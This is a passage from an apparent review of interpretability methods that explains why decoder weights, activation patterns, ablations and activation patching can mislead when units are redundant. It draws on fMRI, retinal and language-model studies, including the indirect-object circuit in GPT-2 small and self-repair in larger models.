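The signal has a strength of 1 in every unit except the pure noise voxel. Some patterns are slightly larger than 1 because an imperfect decoder shrinks its output. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* divides by the covariance of the true target instead, which would give exactly 1 in these cases. With a single output, this choice rescales all units by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

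A pattern measures how strongly a unit expresses the signal but not how noisy the unit is. In the duplicate example, both units have a pattern of 1.10, although $X_2$ is noisier and decodes less well by itself. Patterns also give every copy full credit, so they don't show whether two units carry the same or different information.

The formula assumes that each unit's activity is linearly related to the decoded signal and that the rest of the activity is uncorrelated with the decoder's output. With one output, the rest is automatically uncorrelated, because the pattern is a regression slope. If there are several outputs, none may be a linear combination of the others. In practice, it is harder to ensure that the output is a good estimate of the signal, which matters because the pattern describes each unit's relation to the output, not to the signal itself.

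Regularisation can violate that condition. For a ridge decoder, the covariance of each unit with the output is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, \hat S) = \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, S) - \lambda w_i$$

In the noise-cancelling example, a ridge penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ changes the weights to 0.84 and −0.76. These no longer cancel the noise completely, so the noise voxel's pattern rises from zero to about 8% of the other voxel's. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* warns that regularisation, class labels and correlations between sources can even affect a pattern's sign, and therefore uses only the pattern's size. The transformation does help with the near-copies, where lasso gave the second unit a weight of zero but its pattern is 99% of the first unit's.

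Without a penalty, $\lambda$ is zero, and the equation gives a pattern equal to each unit's covariance with the signal, up to a common factor, which the researcher could have calculated without fitting a decoder. *From ERPs to MVPA Using the Amsterdam Decoding and Modeling Toolbox (ADAM)* makes the corresponding point for two classes of stimulus, where the pattern equals the difference between their average responses. So agreement between the pattern and a conventional map of average responses is a useful check on the analysis, but it isn't independent evidence.

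### Which causal conclusions follow

A strong activation pattern shows that a unit carries the signal, but it doesn't establish what caused the unit's activity or what that activity affects. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, argue that answering such questions requires knowing whether the experiment starts from a stimulus or a response, as well as whether the model encodes or decodes.

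In a stimulus-based experiment, the researcher chooses the stimulus, ideally at random, and then records brain activity. If a voxel's activity varies with the stimulus, the stimulus must have caused the variation, directly or through other parts of the brain. The activity came later, so it can't have caused the stimulus, and random choice rules out a common cause. In a response-based experiment, the researcher relates brain activity to something the person does, such as pressing a button. A voxel that predicts the button press may help cause it, or another brain area may cause both. Weichwald and colleagues conclude that only encoding models in stimulus-based experiments support unambiguous causal interpretations.

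Decoding models are ambiguous even when the stimulus is random, as the noise-cancelling voxel shows. But Weichwald and colleagues find that fitting both an encoding model and a decoding model to the same data can reveal more than either does alone. With a random stimulus, the combined results can be interpreted as follows.

| Activity varies with the stimulus | Improves decoding given the other units | Conclusion |
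|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The stimulus affects the unit, directly or indirectly |
| Yes | No | The stimulus affects the unit only through other recorded units |
| No | Yes | The stimulus does not affect the unit, which helps by revealing noise or the brain's background state |
| No | No | The stimulus does not affect the unit, and the unit does not help to remove noise |

The duplicate with extra noise belongs in the second row. The conclusion is right because the signal reaches $X_2$ only through $X_1$. The noise-cancelling voxel belongs in the third row.

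These inferences assume that independence in the data reflects a missing causal link. That assumption fails if two influences happen to cancel or if one unit exactly copies another. If the stimulus drives two identical units directly, neither adds anything to the other, so both fall in the second row. The table would then imply that the stimulus reaches each unit only through the other, which is impossible. Noisy copies avoid this contradiction in principle because each adds a little, but the addition may be too small to detect. With ten copies it was only 0.001 of the variance, so a researcher might easily place all ten in the wrong row. A lasso weight of zero is even weaker evidence, since it may only mean that a similar unit had a slightly higher correlation with the signal.

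### Do networks depend on the units that decode best?

In an artificial network, a researcher can check directly whether the units that are best for decoding are also the ones the network needs. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) did this in *Much Easier Said Than Done* for AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

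For each class, such as bookcases, they sorted the units in every layer by selectivity (the difference between a unit's average activity for that class and for other classes) and magnitude (its average activity overall). They used these measures to divide the units into a four-by-four grid, with the same number of units in each cell. They fitted a linear decoder to each cell's activity to test how well it identified the class. Separately, they set all the units in each cell to zero, left the rest of the network unchanged, and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. They used 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for the other networks.

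Decoding and ablation favored different units. Decoding worked best with units at both extremes of selectivity, including those that responded much more to other classes than to the target. Ablation did the most damage in the cell with the most selective and most active units. In AlexNet, ablating that cell in the third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. For juncos, a kind of small bird, ablating a cell in any layer lowered the rank by no more than 60 places. Few other cells mattered in AlexNet and VGG16, while the damage was less concentrated in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. Hayne and colleagues conclude that decoders are a guide to a network's function only to the extent that the units they identify overlap with the causally important ones.

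Redundancy may explain part of the mismatch, because each ablation left 15 cells intact that could have carried the same information. Replacing activity with zero probably explains part of it too. A unit that responds mainly to other classes is informative about bookcases because its activity is low when one appears. Setting it to zero on pictures of bookcases therefore changes little, whether or not another unit carries the same information. Zeroing a highly active unit also removes more from the next layer's input than zeroing a weakly active one with the same connections. Setting the units to a typical value for other classes, or ablating several cells together, would help separate these explanations.

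### Erasing most of a decoder's input

With brain data, researchers usually run the same kind of test inside the decoder. Lin, Sprague and Singh (2022), in *Redundancy and dependency in brain activities*, trained a small neural network on fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs to identify which of 171 categories, such as people, cars or sky, appeared in each picture. They then set a growing fraction of the voxels to zero. When they chose the voxels at random, performance stayed about the same until they had erased 80% to 90% of all voxels, and fell most steeply beyond 95%.

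One participant's data had 15,724 voxels, so erasing 90% still left nearly 1,600 scattered over the visual areas. Most erased voxels probably had a surviving voxel nearby with a similar signal. In a related task, a network had to reconstruct the activity of all the voxels from those that remained. When Lin and colleagues erased blocks of neighbouring voxels in this task, performance declined more steadily, which suggests that much of the redundancy is local. Some of this local redundancy may come from shared blood flow rather than shared processing, so the 80% to 90% figure can't be read as the fraction of the brain's own signals that is redundant.

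Lin and colleagues also erased all the voxels in areas that respond selectively to faces and bodies, and the classifier recognised the category "person" almost as well as before. Other voxels must therefore have contained enough information to identify pictures of people, though not necessarily information about faces or bodies, since these pictures may also differ from others in setting or composition. The main text doesn't specify whether the classifier was retrained after each erasure. Without retraining, the result means that the original classifier had never depended much on those areas, whereas with retraining it means only that a new classifier could do without them.

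### What an ablated decoder can show about a brain

Lin and colleagues describe erasing a region's signals as a convenient way to emulate a lesion. The comparison is misleading because the remaining voxels were recorded while the region was working. After real damage, every area that depended on the region would change as well.

The duplicate example shows how much erasing an area from the data can differ from damaging it. Let $X_1$ be one brain area, and let $X_2$ be a second area that gets its signal from $X_1$ and controls the person's response. If a researcher erases $X_1$ from the data and refits the decoder, the explained variance falls from 0.909 to 0.833, because $X_2$ still contains the signal. Damaging $X_1$ would leave only noise in $X_2$, and the explained variance would fall to zero. Erasing $X_2$ from the data leaves the explained variance at 0.909, but damaging it would disconnect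 the signal from the response. The person needs both areas, even though erasing either one has little or no effect on the decoder.

Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026), in *Many Brains, One Geometry*, trained one decoder on eight collections of fMRI data. The decoder ranks candidate images by how well they match a pattern of brain activity. The correct image was among the top ten on 15.4% of trials. After training, the researchers masked nine groups of brain regions one at a time.

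| Masked regions | Change in top-ten accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ventral visual areas, which process objects | −4.8 |
| Early visual cortex | −3.5 |
| Parietal areas involved in attention | −1.2 |
| Mixed group of other regions | −1.0 |
| Motion-selective visual areas | −0.9 |

Masking the other four groups had small effects. Which regions mattered most also depended on what the picture showed. For pictures of tennis, masking the parietal attention areas lowered accuracy by 8.0 points, nearly as much as the 8.7 points for the ventral areas. These results are good evidence about which inputs the trained decoder relies on. But a small drop in accuracy could mean that a region carries little information, that other regions carry the same information, or that the decoder never learned to use it. Khajehnejad and colleagues found that the ablations broadly agreed with a second measure,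 the output's sensitivity to each input. But they note that both measures come from the same model and data, so they do not independently establish that a brain region is selective for a category.

*Neurons++* tests whether a decoder relies most on the regions that each stimulus activates. The researchers set each of eight regions to zero in turn and measured how much the decoder's internal description of the picture changed. For each of 1,200 samples, they correlated these eight changes with the activity of the eight regions. The average rank correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.27 when they used the activity from another random sample. This gap was much smaller when they divided the voxels into random groups of the same sizes.

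Part of this result is expected from the method. In a linear model, setting a voxel to zero changes the output by the voxel's weight times its activity, so strongly active regions tend to have larger effects even if the weights are arbitrary. The random groups control well for a region's size but less well for its activity, because mixing voxels from all over the visual system evens out the differences between groups.

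The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting the voxels in face-selective areas to a high value and reducing the rest to a tenth of their recorded activity. An automatic score of the reconstructed pictures' resemblance to faces rose from 0.665 to 0.997. This shows that the decoder associates those voxels with faces. Nobody stimulated the viewer's brain, so the test can't show what the viewer would have seen.

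The same limit applies to recordings from single cells. In *Attention maps reveal stimulus-dependent retinal population codes*, Miqueles, Palacios and colleagues (2026) recorded from pieces of mouse retina while showing them either flashes of light or a moving ball. They trained a transformer decoder to reconstruct the stimulus from the cells' spikes. For the first retina, it accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the flashes, using 512 cells, and 97.8% of the variance in the ball's position, using 490. A transformer is a network that computes "attention" weights, which set how strongly each input contributes. The researchers ranked the cells by their average attention and removed them from the input in that order, or in random order for comparison.

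Across eight separately trained decoders, performance fell much faster when the researchers removed the high-attention cells first. The decline was steeper for the flash than for the ball. Miqueles and colleagues describe this as a direct causal link between attention and the importance of the cells. The link is causal within the decoder, since removing those inputs impairs its predictions, but the researchers removed the cells only from the data, after the retina had responded. They also tested each trained decoder without refitting it, so the remaining cells may carry information that the decoder hadn't learned to use. Refitting it without the high-attention cells would show how much of their information the remaining cells also carry. To find out whether the animal needs the high-attention cells, an experimenter would have to silence them in a living eye and test what the animal can still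 see.

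## What single ablations miss when causes are redundant

Ablating a unit inside a working system forces everything downstream to run without it, unlike erasing the unit from recorded data, but ablation can still miss a unit that the system uses. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the definition of causation behind such tests, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In 1973 Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if it happens when the other does and would not have happened without it. When two causes are both present and either could produce the effect alone, neither passes this test.

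### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, and the same is true of Billy, so by Lewis's test neither of them broke it. This is overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. The two cat detectors joined by an "or" rule are another example.

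In preemption, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have shattered it if Suzy had missed. Preemption in a neural network means that one component, while active, cancels the effect another would otherwise have. Mueller's examples are backup heads, attention heads that take over when others fail.

A truth table shows what ablation can and cannot detect. In the table, 1 means a component carries its normal signal and 0 means it does not.

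| A | B | A or B | A and B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ablating A in an intact system moves it from the bottom row to the row above, which changes the "and" output and the sum but not the "or" output.

Preemption has the same truth table as "or", since the bottle breaks unless both rocks are missing. An experimenter who only switches the two causes on and off and watches the output can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination. They also have to measure whether B's own contribution changes when they remove A. Mueller writes that single ablations would reveal A in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates imperfectly, but if it compensates fully, ablating A doesn't change the output either.

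The problem remains in real networks, which are rarely all or nothing. Mueller describes two neurons that feed a third whose activity levels off. For example, suppose either neuron alone raises the output to 0.9 and both together raise it to 0.99. Ablating one lowers the output by 0.09, while ablating both lowers it by 0.99. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time and ignores drops below 0.1 would therefore discard both, as with the ten noisy copies. Mueller argues that such omissions could bias the findings, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

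Two components can also look redundant because the test prompts are too narrow. In another of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both make the model more likely to answer with a country's name. On questions that contain both kinds of term, ablating either neuron alone may have little effect. A wider range of questions would reveal their different roles.

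It is not clear how common strict overdetermination is. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model, although there were already examples of preemption. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a measurable effect.

### Noising and denoising

Researchers often replace a component's activity with the activity it would have on a different prompt, rather than with zero or its mean. This technique, called activation patching, uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one. A clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good language model continues with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes something the task depends on, for instance by replacing the second "John" with "Alice", so that no name occurs twice.

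In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces one component's activity with its activity from the corrupted prompt, and measures how far performance falls. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt, restore one component's clean activity, and measure how far performance rises. Noising therefore starts from the bottom row of the truth table, and denoising starts from the top row.

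| Rule | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 |

Noising detects components that the output depends on when everything else works. It misses redundant causes, which denoising detects by testing whether restoring a component improves the output when everything else is corrupted. Mueller recommends using both interventions and counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

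### Automated searches and the "or" gate

Researchers often want a whole circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for some behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested three automated searches on a tiny network whose circuit they knew. Two attention heads produce the values $x$ and $y$, and the next layer computes

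$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x - y)$$

When each value is 0 or 1, the result is 1 if at least one head outputs 1, so the layer is an "or" gate. On the test input both heads output 1, and a complete search should return both heads.

One of the methods, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes every connection whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. It deleted the connection from one head because the other head was enough. The other head then became necessary, so ACDC kept it. The order of the search determines which head it keeps. Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep by balancing accuracy against size, also found only one of the two heads.

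HISP, which uses gradients to rank heads, found neither head. A gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change in a component. With $x = y = 1$, the expression $1 - x - y$ is −1, so a small change in either head leaves it below zero and does not affect the output. Both gradients are therefore exactly zero. Conmy and colleagues say that many easy fixes exist, but they consider explaining real language models more important. They mention a later gradient-based method that performed very well even though it was no better at finding "or" gates.

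*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to three types of gate, AND, OR and ADDER, which correspond to the three rules in the truth table. It shows that noising can recover all the inputs of AND gates but not of OR gates, that the reverse is true of denoising, and that either method can recover all the inputs of ADDER gates. This suggests labelling a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

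To check these labels, Chen and colleagues removed either one or two connections into the same component of the language model GPT-2 small. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. These results support the labels because the labelling method never compared one removal with two. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this is weaker evidence because a connection gets the OR label only if noising fails to find it.

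The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some additive connections will be labelled AND because the denoising search stopped too early. Chen and colleagues therefore keep roughly the same number from each search, but this is a convention and doesn't prove that the labels are right.

They found that OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, whereas AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than either, which fits Mueller's expectation that most effects are additive.

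A missing OR input is easy to overlook because researchers usually test a circuit by running it alone, and a circuit with only one input per OR gate can pass that test. Removing the circuit from the model reveals the omission, because the input left out of the circuit is still in the model and keeps the behaviour going. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing circuits found by noising and denoising together did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone.

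Circuits found with both procedures also varied less between runs. On the task of choosing between Mary and John, Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and compared the resulting circuits. At 1,000 connections per circuit, the average difference between circuits was larger with noising alone than with both procedures, by about 22 connections for ACDC and about 90 for a method that learns a mask. Some of a search's apparent instability may therefore come from arbitrary choices between redundant inputs.

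### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of redundancy in a language model comes from this same task, called indirect object identification, in which the model has to name the person who receives the drink. Researchers measure its success by subtracting its logit for "John" from its logit for "Mary". Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

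In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Nine of these help detect that "John" has already appeared and where. They pass this information to four "S-inhibition" heads, which help three name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name movers push towards the wrong name. The remaining eight are backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report an average margin of 2.57 in the intact model. Removing all three name movers lowers it by only 0.28, to 2.29, although these heads normally write the answer. The same removal raises the backups' direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68. This increase looks more like preemption than simultaneous overdetermination, although the backups already contribute somewhat in the intact model.

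When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damages from removing each head separately. The scores from single ablations therefore added up to just over half of the joint effect.

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they already suspected that the three name movers shared a function and removed them as a group. Without such a hypothesis, a researcher would have to test combinations of heads without knowing which ones matter. This small model has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have far more.

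### What a noising score contains

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a noising score mixes a component's own effect with an interaction between that component and the rest of the model. Separating the two requires the model's output $Y$ from four runs.

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest of the model clean** | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ |
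| **Rest of the model corrupted** | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{00}$ |

The first subscript refers to the rest of the model and the second to the component. The score from noising is $Y_{11} - Y_{10}$, and the score from denoising is $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$. The interaction is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising score the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the noising score the natural indirect effect (NIE), so that

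$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

The names can be confusing because Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect matches what they call the pure effect. The equation is simple arithmetic and holds for any model. The table applies it to the three gates and to the worked example of two noisy copies with a fixed readout, where corrupting a unit means setting it to its mean.

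| System | Pure effect of one unit | Interaction | Noising score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| A + B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two noisy copies | 0.703 | −0.454 | 0.249 |

In the last row, restoring one copy while the other stays at its mean explains 0.703 of the signal's variance, but removing one copy from the intact pair lowers the explained share by only 0.249. The interaction is negative when a unit has less effect with the rest of the system working, as happens with redundant units, and positive when it has more.

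Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. When a researcher patches one head, its new output is added to the contributions of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. Later layers then process the sum, usually non-linearly, so the effect of the patch can depend on those other contributions.

The interaction depends on how the function computed by the later layers curves between the four runs. Suppose the component and the rest each add 1 to a total $z$. If the later layers return $z$ unchanged, the interaction is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. If they return $z^2$, it is $4 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 2$. If they cap the total at 1, it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$.

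Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for smooth functions of many variables. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. If $\Psi$ is the function that turns the residual stream into the output, then

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max_{z}\lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert$$

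The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ on the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. The interaction must therefore be small if the two prompts produce similar activity or if the later layers are nearly linear between them. It can also be small in other cases, because effects can cancel.

### How often the two scores disagree

To test whether interactions matter in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in several models twice, by average noising score and by average denoising score. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

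| Task and type of corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, the two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year, "1517" becomes "1501" | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, new names with no repetition | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
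| Indirect object, new names with no repetition | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two indirect-object results for GPT-2 small are the clearest comparison because they use the same model and task. Changing only the corrupted prompts lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509, so findings about which heads matter depend partly on the choice of prompts.

Artificial test cases may hide the problem. Researchers often evaluate search methods on small transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from known programs. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component, because the compiler stores each variable separately. Good results on these programs therefore don't show that a method can handle components that interact.

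### Why removing the interaction doesn't fix the ranking

Subtracting the interaction to correct noising scores, then ranking components by their pure effects, creates new errors. The heads of the indirect-object circuit illustrate why. The scores below are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, in which the corrupted prompt uses new names and repeats none of them. L9H9 stands for head 9 in layer 9.

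| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising score | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
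| L4H11 | Detects repetition | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |

Noising greatly understates the name movers' effects. Corrupting L9H6 raises the margin, so it ranks among the three most harmful of the 144 heads by noising, although it has the second-largest pure effect. The four backups that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect but between 15th and 128th by noising.

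Ranking by pure effect recovers these heads but misses others. Noising places all nine heads that help detect the repeated name in the top 26, but pure effect places only L5H5 there. These nine heads depend on a chain of other components, so their effect resembles an AND gate. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run supplies information about a repetition, but the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, and the heads that would use the information are still processing the wrong names. A name mover's output, by contrast, promotes "Mary" directly, so restoring it helps even when everything else is corrupted.

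Choosing a milder corruption doesn't solve this either. When the two names swap places, the interaction almost disappears and the two rankings nearly agree. But noising then ranks none of the circuit's four induction heads in the top 26, not even L5H5, which it ranked second with the other corruption. Both prompts contain a repeated name, so noising a head that mainly signals the repetition has little effect. Agreement between the two scores therefore doesn't show that either has found every relevant head.

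Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. This is sensible because a head can have a noising score near zero either because it has no effect or because a large negative interaction offsets its large pure effect, and the difference is important. The averages still hide a lot of variation, since for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

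### Interactions between particular heads

A head's interaction with the rest of the model does not identify which other heads are involved. To find them, the researcher has to ablate heads together and compare the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages, as with the two noisy copies. The difference, $D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B)$, is how much more damage ablating A does when B is gone than when B is intact, and it is positive for redundant heads. The four-run formula subtracts the effect with the rest corrupted from the effect with the rest intact, which is the opposite order, so it gives redundant units a negative interaction.

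With more than two heads, the joint damage equals the sum of the separate damages plus an interaction for every pair, triple and larger group. The 26 heads in this circuit have more than 67 million such interactions. To avoid computing them all, researchers usually test chosen groups or average a head's effect over many subsets.

The chosen groups can contradict what the single-head scores suggest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the three name movers barely changed the effects of three backups, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0. These are among four backups that resemble name movers and have negative interactions with the rest of the model, so one might expect their effects to grow. Among other backups, the effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

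These changes sum to about 1.06 across all eight backups, and L11H2 accounts for more than half of that. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups as a group take over much of the work, but it suggests that a few heads do most of the compensating. It also means that a head's negative interaction with the rest of the model is not enough to label it a backup for any particular component.

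MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that follow the attention heads, can also be redundant in this way. GPT-2 small relies partly on them in another task, choosing a later year. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the block in layer 1 lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Earlier work had described most of the early blocks as a chain in which each relies on those before it. In a pure chain, ablating both should do less damage than the sum, because losing an early block already makes the later ones less useful.

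Removing more components can do less damage. In the indirect-object task, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when it is ablated, so the sign of their score depends on what else the researcher has ablated.

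## How other components respond to an ablation in language models

When researchers removed the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, other heads made up for most of the loss. This is an example of self-repair, in which other components' contributions change after an ablation and partly preserve the behaviour. Self-repair makes ablation scores hard to interpret, because a small drop in performance can mean either that the ablated component did little or that later components offset its removal.

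### Measuring self-repair

A transformer's last step turns the residual stream, the sum of all the components' outputs, into logits. If the scaling in that step stays fixed, each word's logit is a sum with one term per component. That term is the component's direct effect, which excludes any effect it has by changing the input to later components.

If later components did not respond to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly the direct effect that was lost. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

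$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct word's logit. Ablating the head removes this effect but lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair can also be negative, which means that later components did worse without the head. This is common for heads in early layers, which have almost no direct effect but supply information that later layers need.

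### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues had already seen backup heads in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a larger model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For every layer, they calculated the direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 of them to average out the noise, and measured how far the logit fell.

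On most prompts and in most layers, the ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct effect alone. The researchers had expected it to do at least as much, since it could also disrupt later layers.

McGrath and colleagues traced this to two responses. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its direct effect, which they called the Hydra effect. In the intact model, late MLP layers often lower the logit of the preferred answer, which the researchers call erasure. When an attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated, these MLP layers lowered the logit less.

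In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. They were also fairly predictable. When the researchers ablated the attention layer at layer 23, a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of this compensation came from reduced erasure, so even here there was little sign of other components taking over the ablated layer's role.

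A simple model shows why this distinction matters for credit. Suppose one component contributes $x$ and a later one contributes $f$, so the output is $x + f$. If the later component perfectly erases the first, $f = -x$, and the output is zero whether or not the first component is active. If the later component is a perfect backup, $f$ is zero while the first component is active and supplies the missing $x$ when it isn't, so the output is always $x$. Ablating the first component has no effect in either case. With erasure, this correctly shows that the component has no net influence on the output, but with a backup, it hides the fact that the component supplies the signal in the intact model.

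Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup behaviour might be caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so should encourage redundancy. Chinchilla 7B shows backup behaviour but was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

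### Normalisation and anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that later components partly repaired the loss of many heads. Other model families gave similar results, especially in later layers. But the amount of repair for a single head varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model even became more confident in the correct word after losing a head that had promoted it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

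The first is normalisation. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation changes the scale to $S'$, and no later attention or MLP layer responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the scale so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$, so normalisation alone makes up for 0.19 of the loss.

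The scale shrinks more when the ablated head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and the head contributes a vector of length 1. If that vector points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it leaves a length of 9, and normalisation enlarges everything else by 11%. If it is at right angles to the rest, removing it leaves a length of 9.95, and normalisation enlarges everything else by only 0.5%. Normalisation therefore compensates most for the loss of a head when other components write the same signal.

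Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers, on the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. They had to cap the values for individual tokens between 0% and 100%, and they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

The second mechanism is the reduced erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda call it anti-erasure and traced much of it to small numbers of neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the self-repair is $0.7x$. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but in more than 40% of cases for one head, the neuron that contributed most to the repair made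 up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

The neurons involved in the repair changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A list of repair neurons from one set of prompts may therefore be of little use for another.

Rushing and Nanda also question whether backup heads are a separate kind of component. On general text, GPT-2's backup name movers sometimes copy names without ablation. They also started copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the primary name movers normally read. This may be because several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it removes the signal that would have prompted the others. That explanation can't apply to every head, since the researchers noticed little repair of heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the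 previous word.

### What to put in place of an ablated activation

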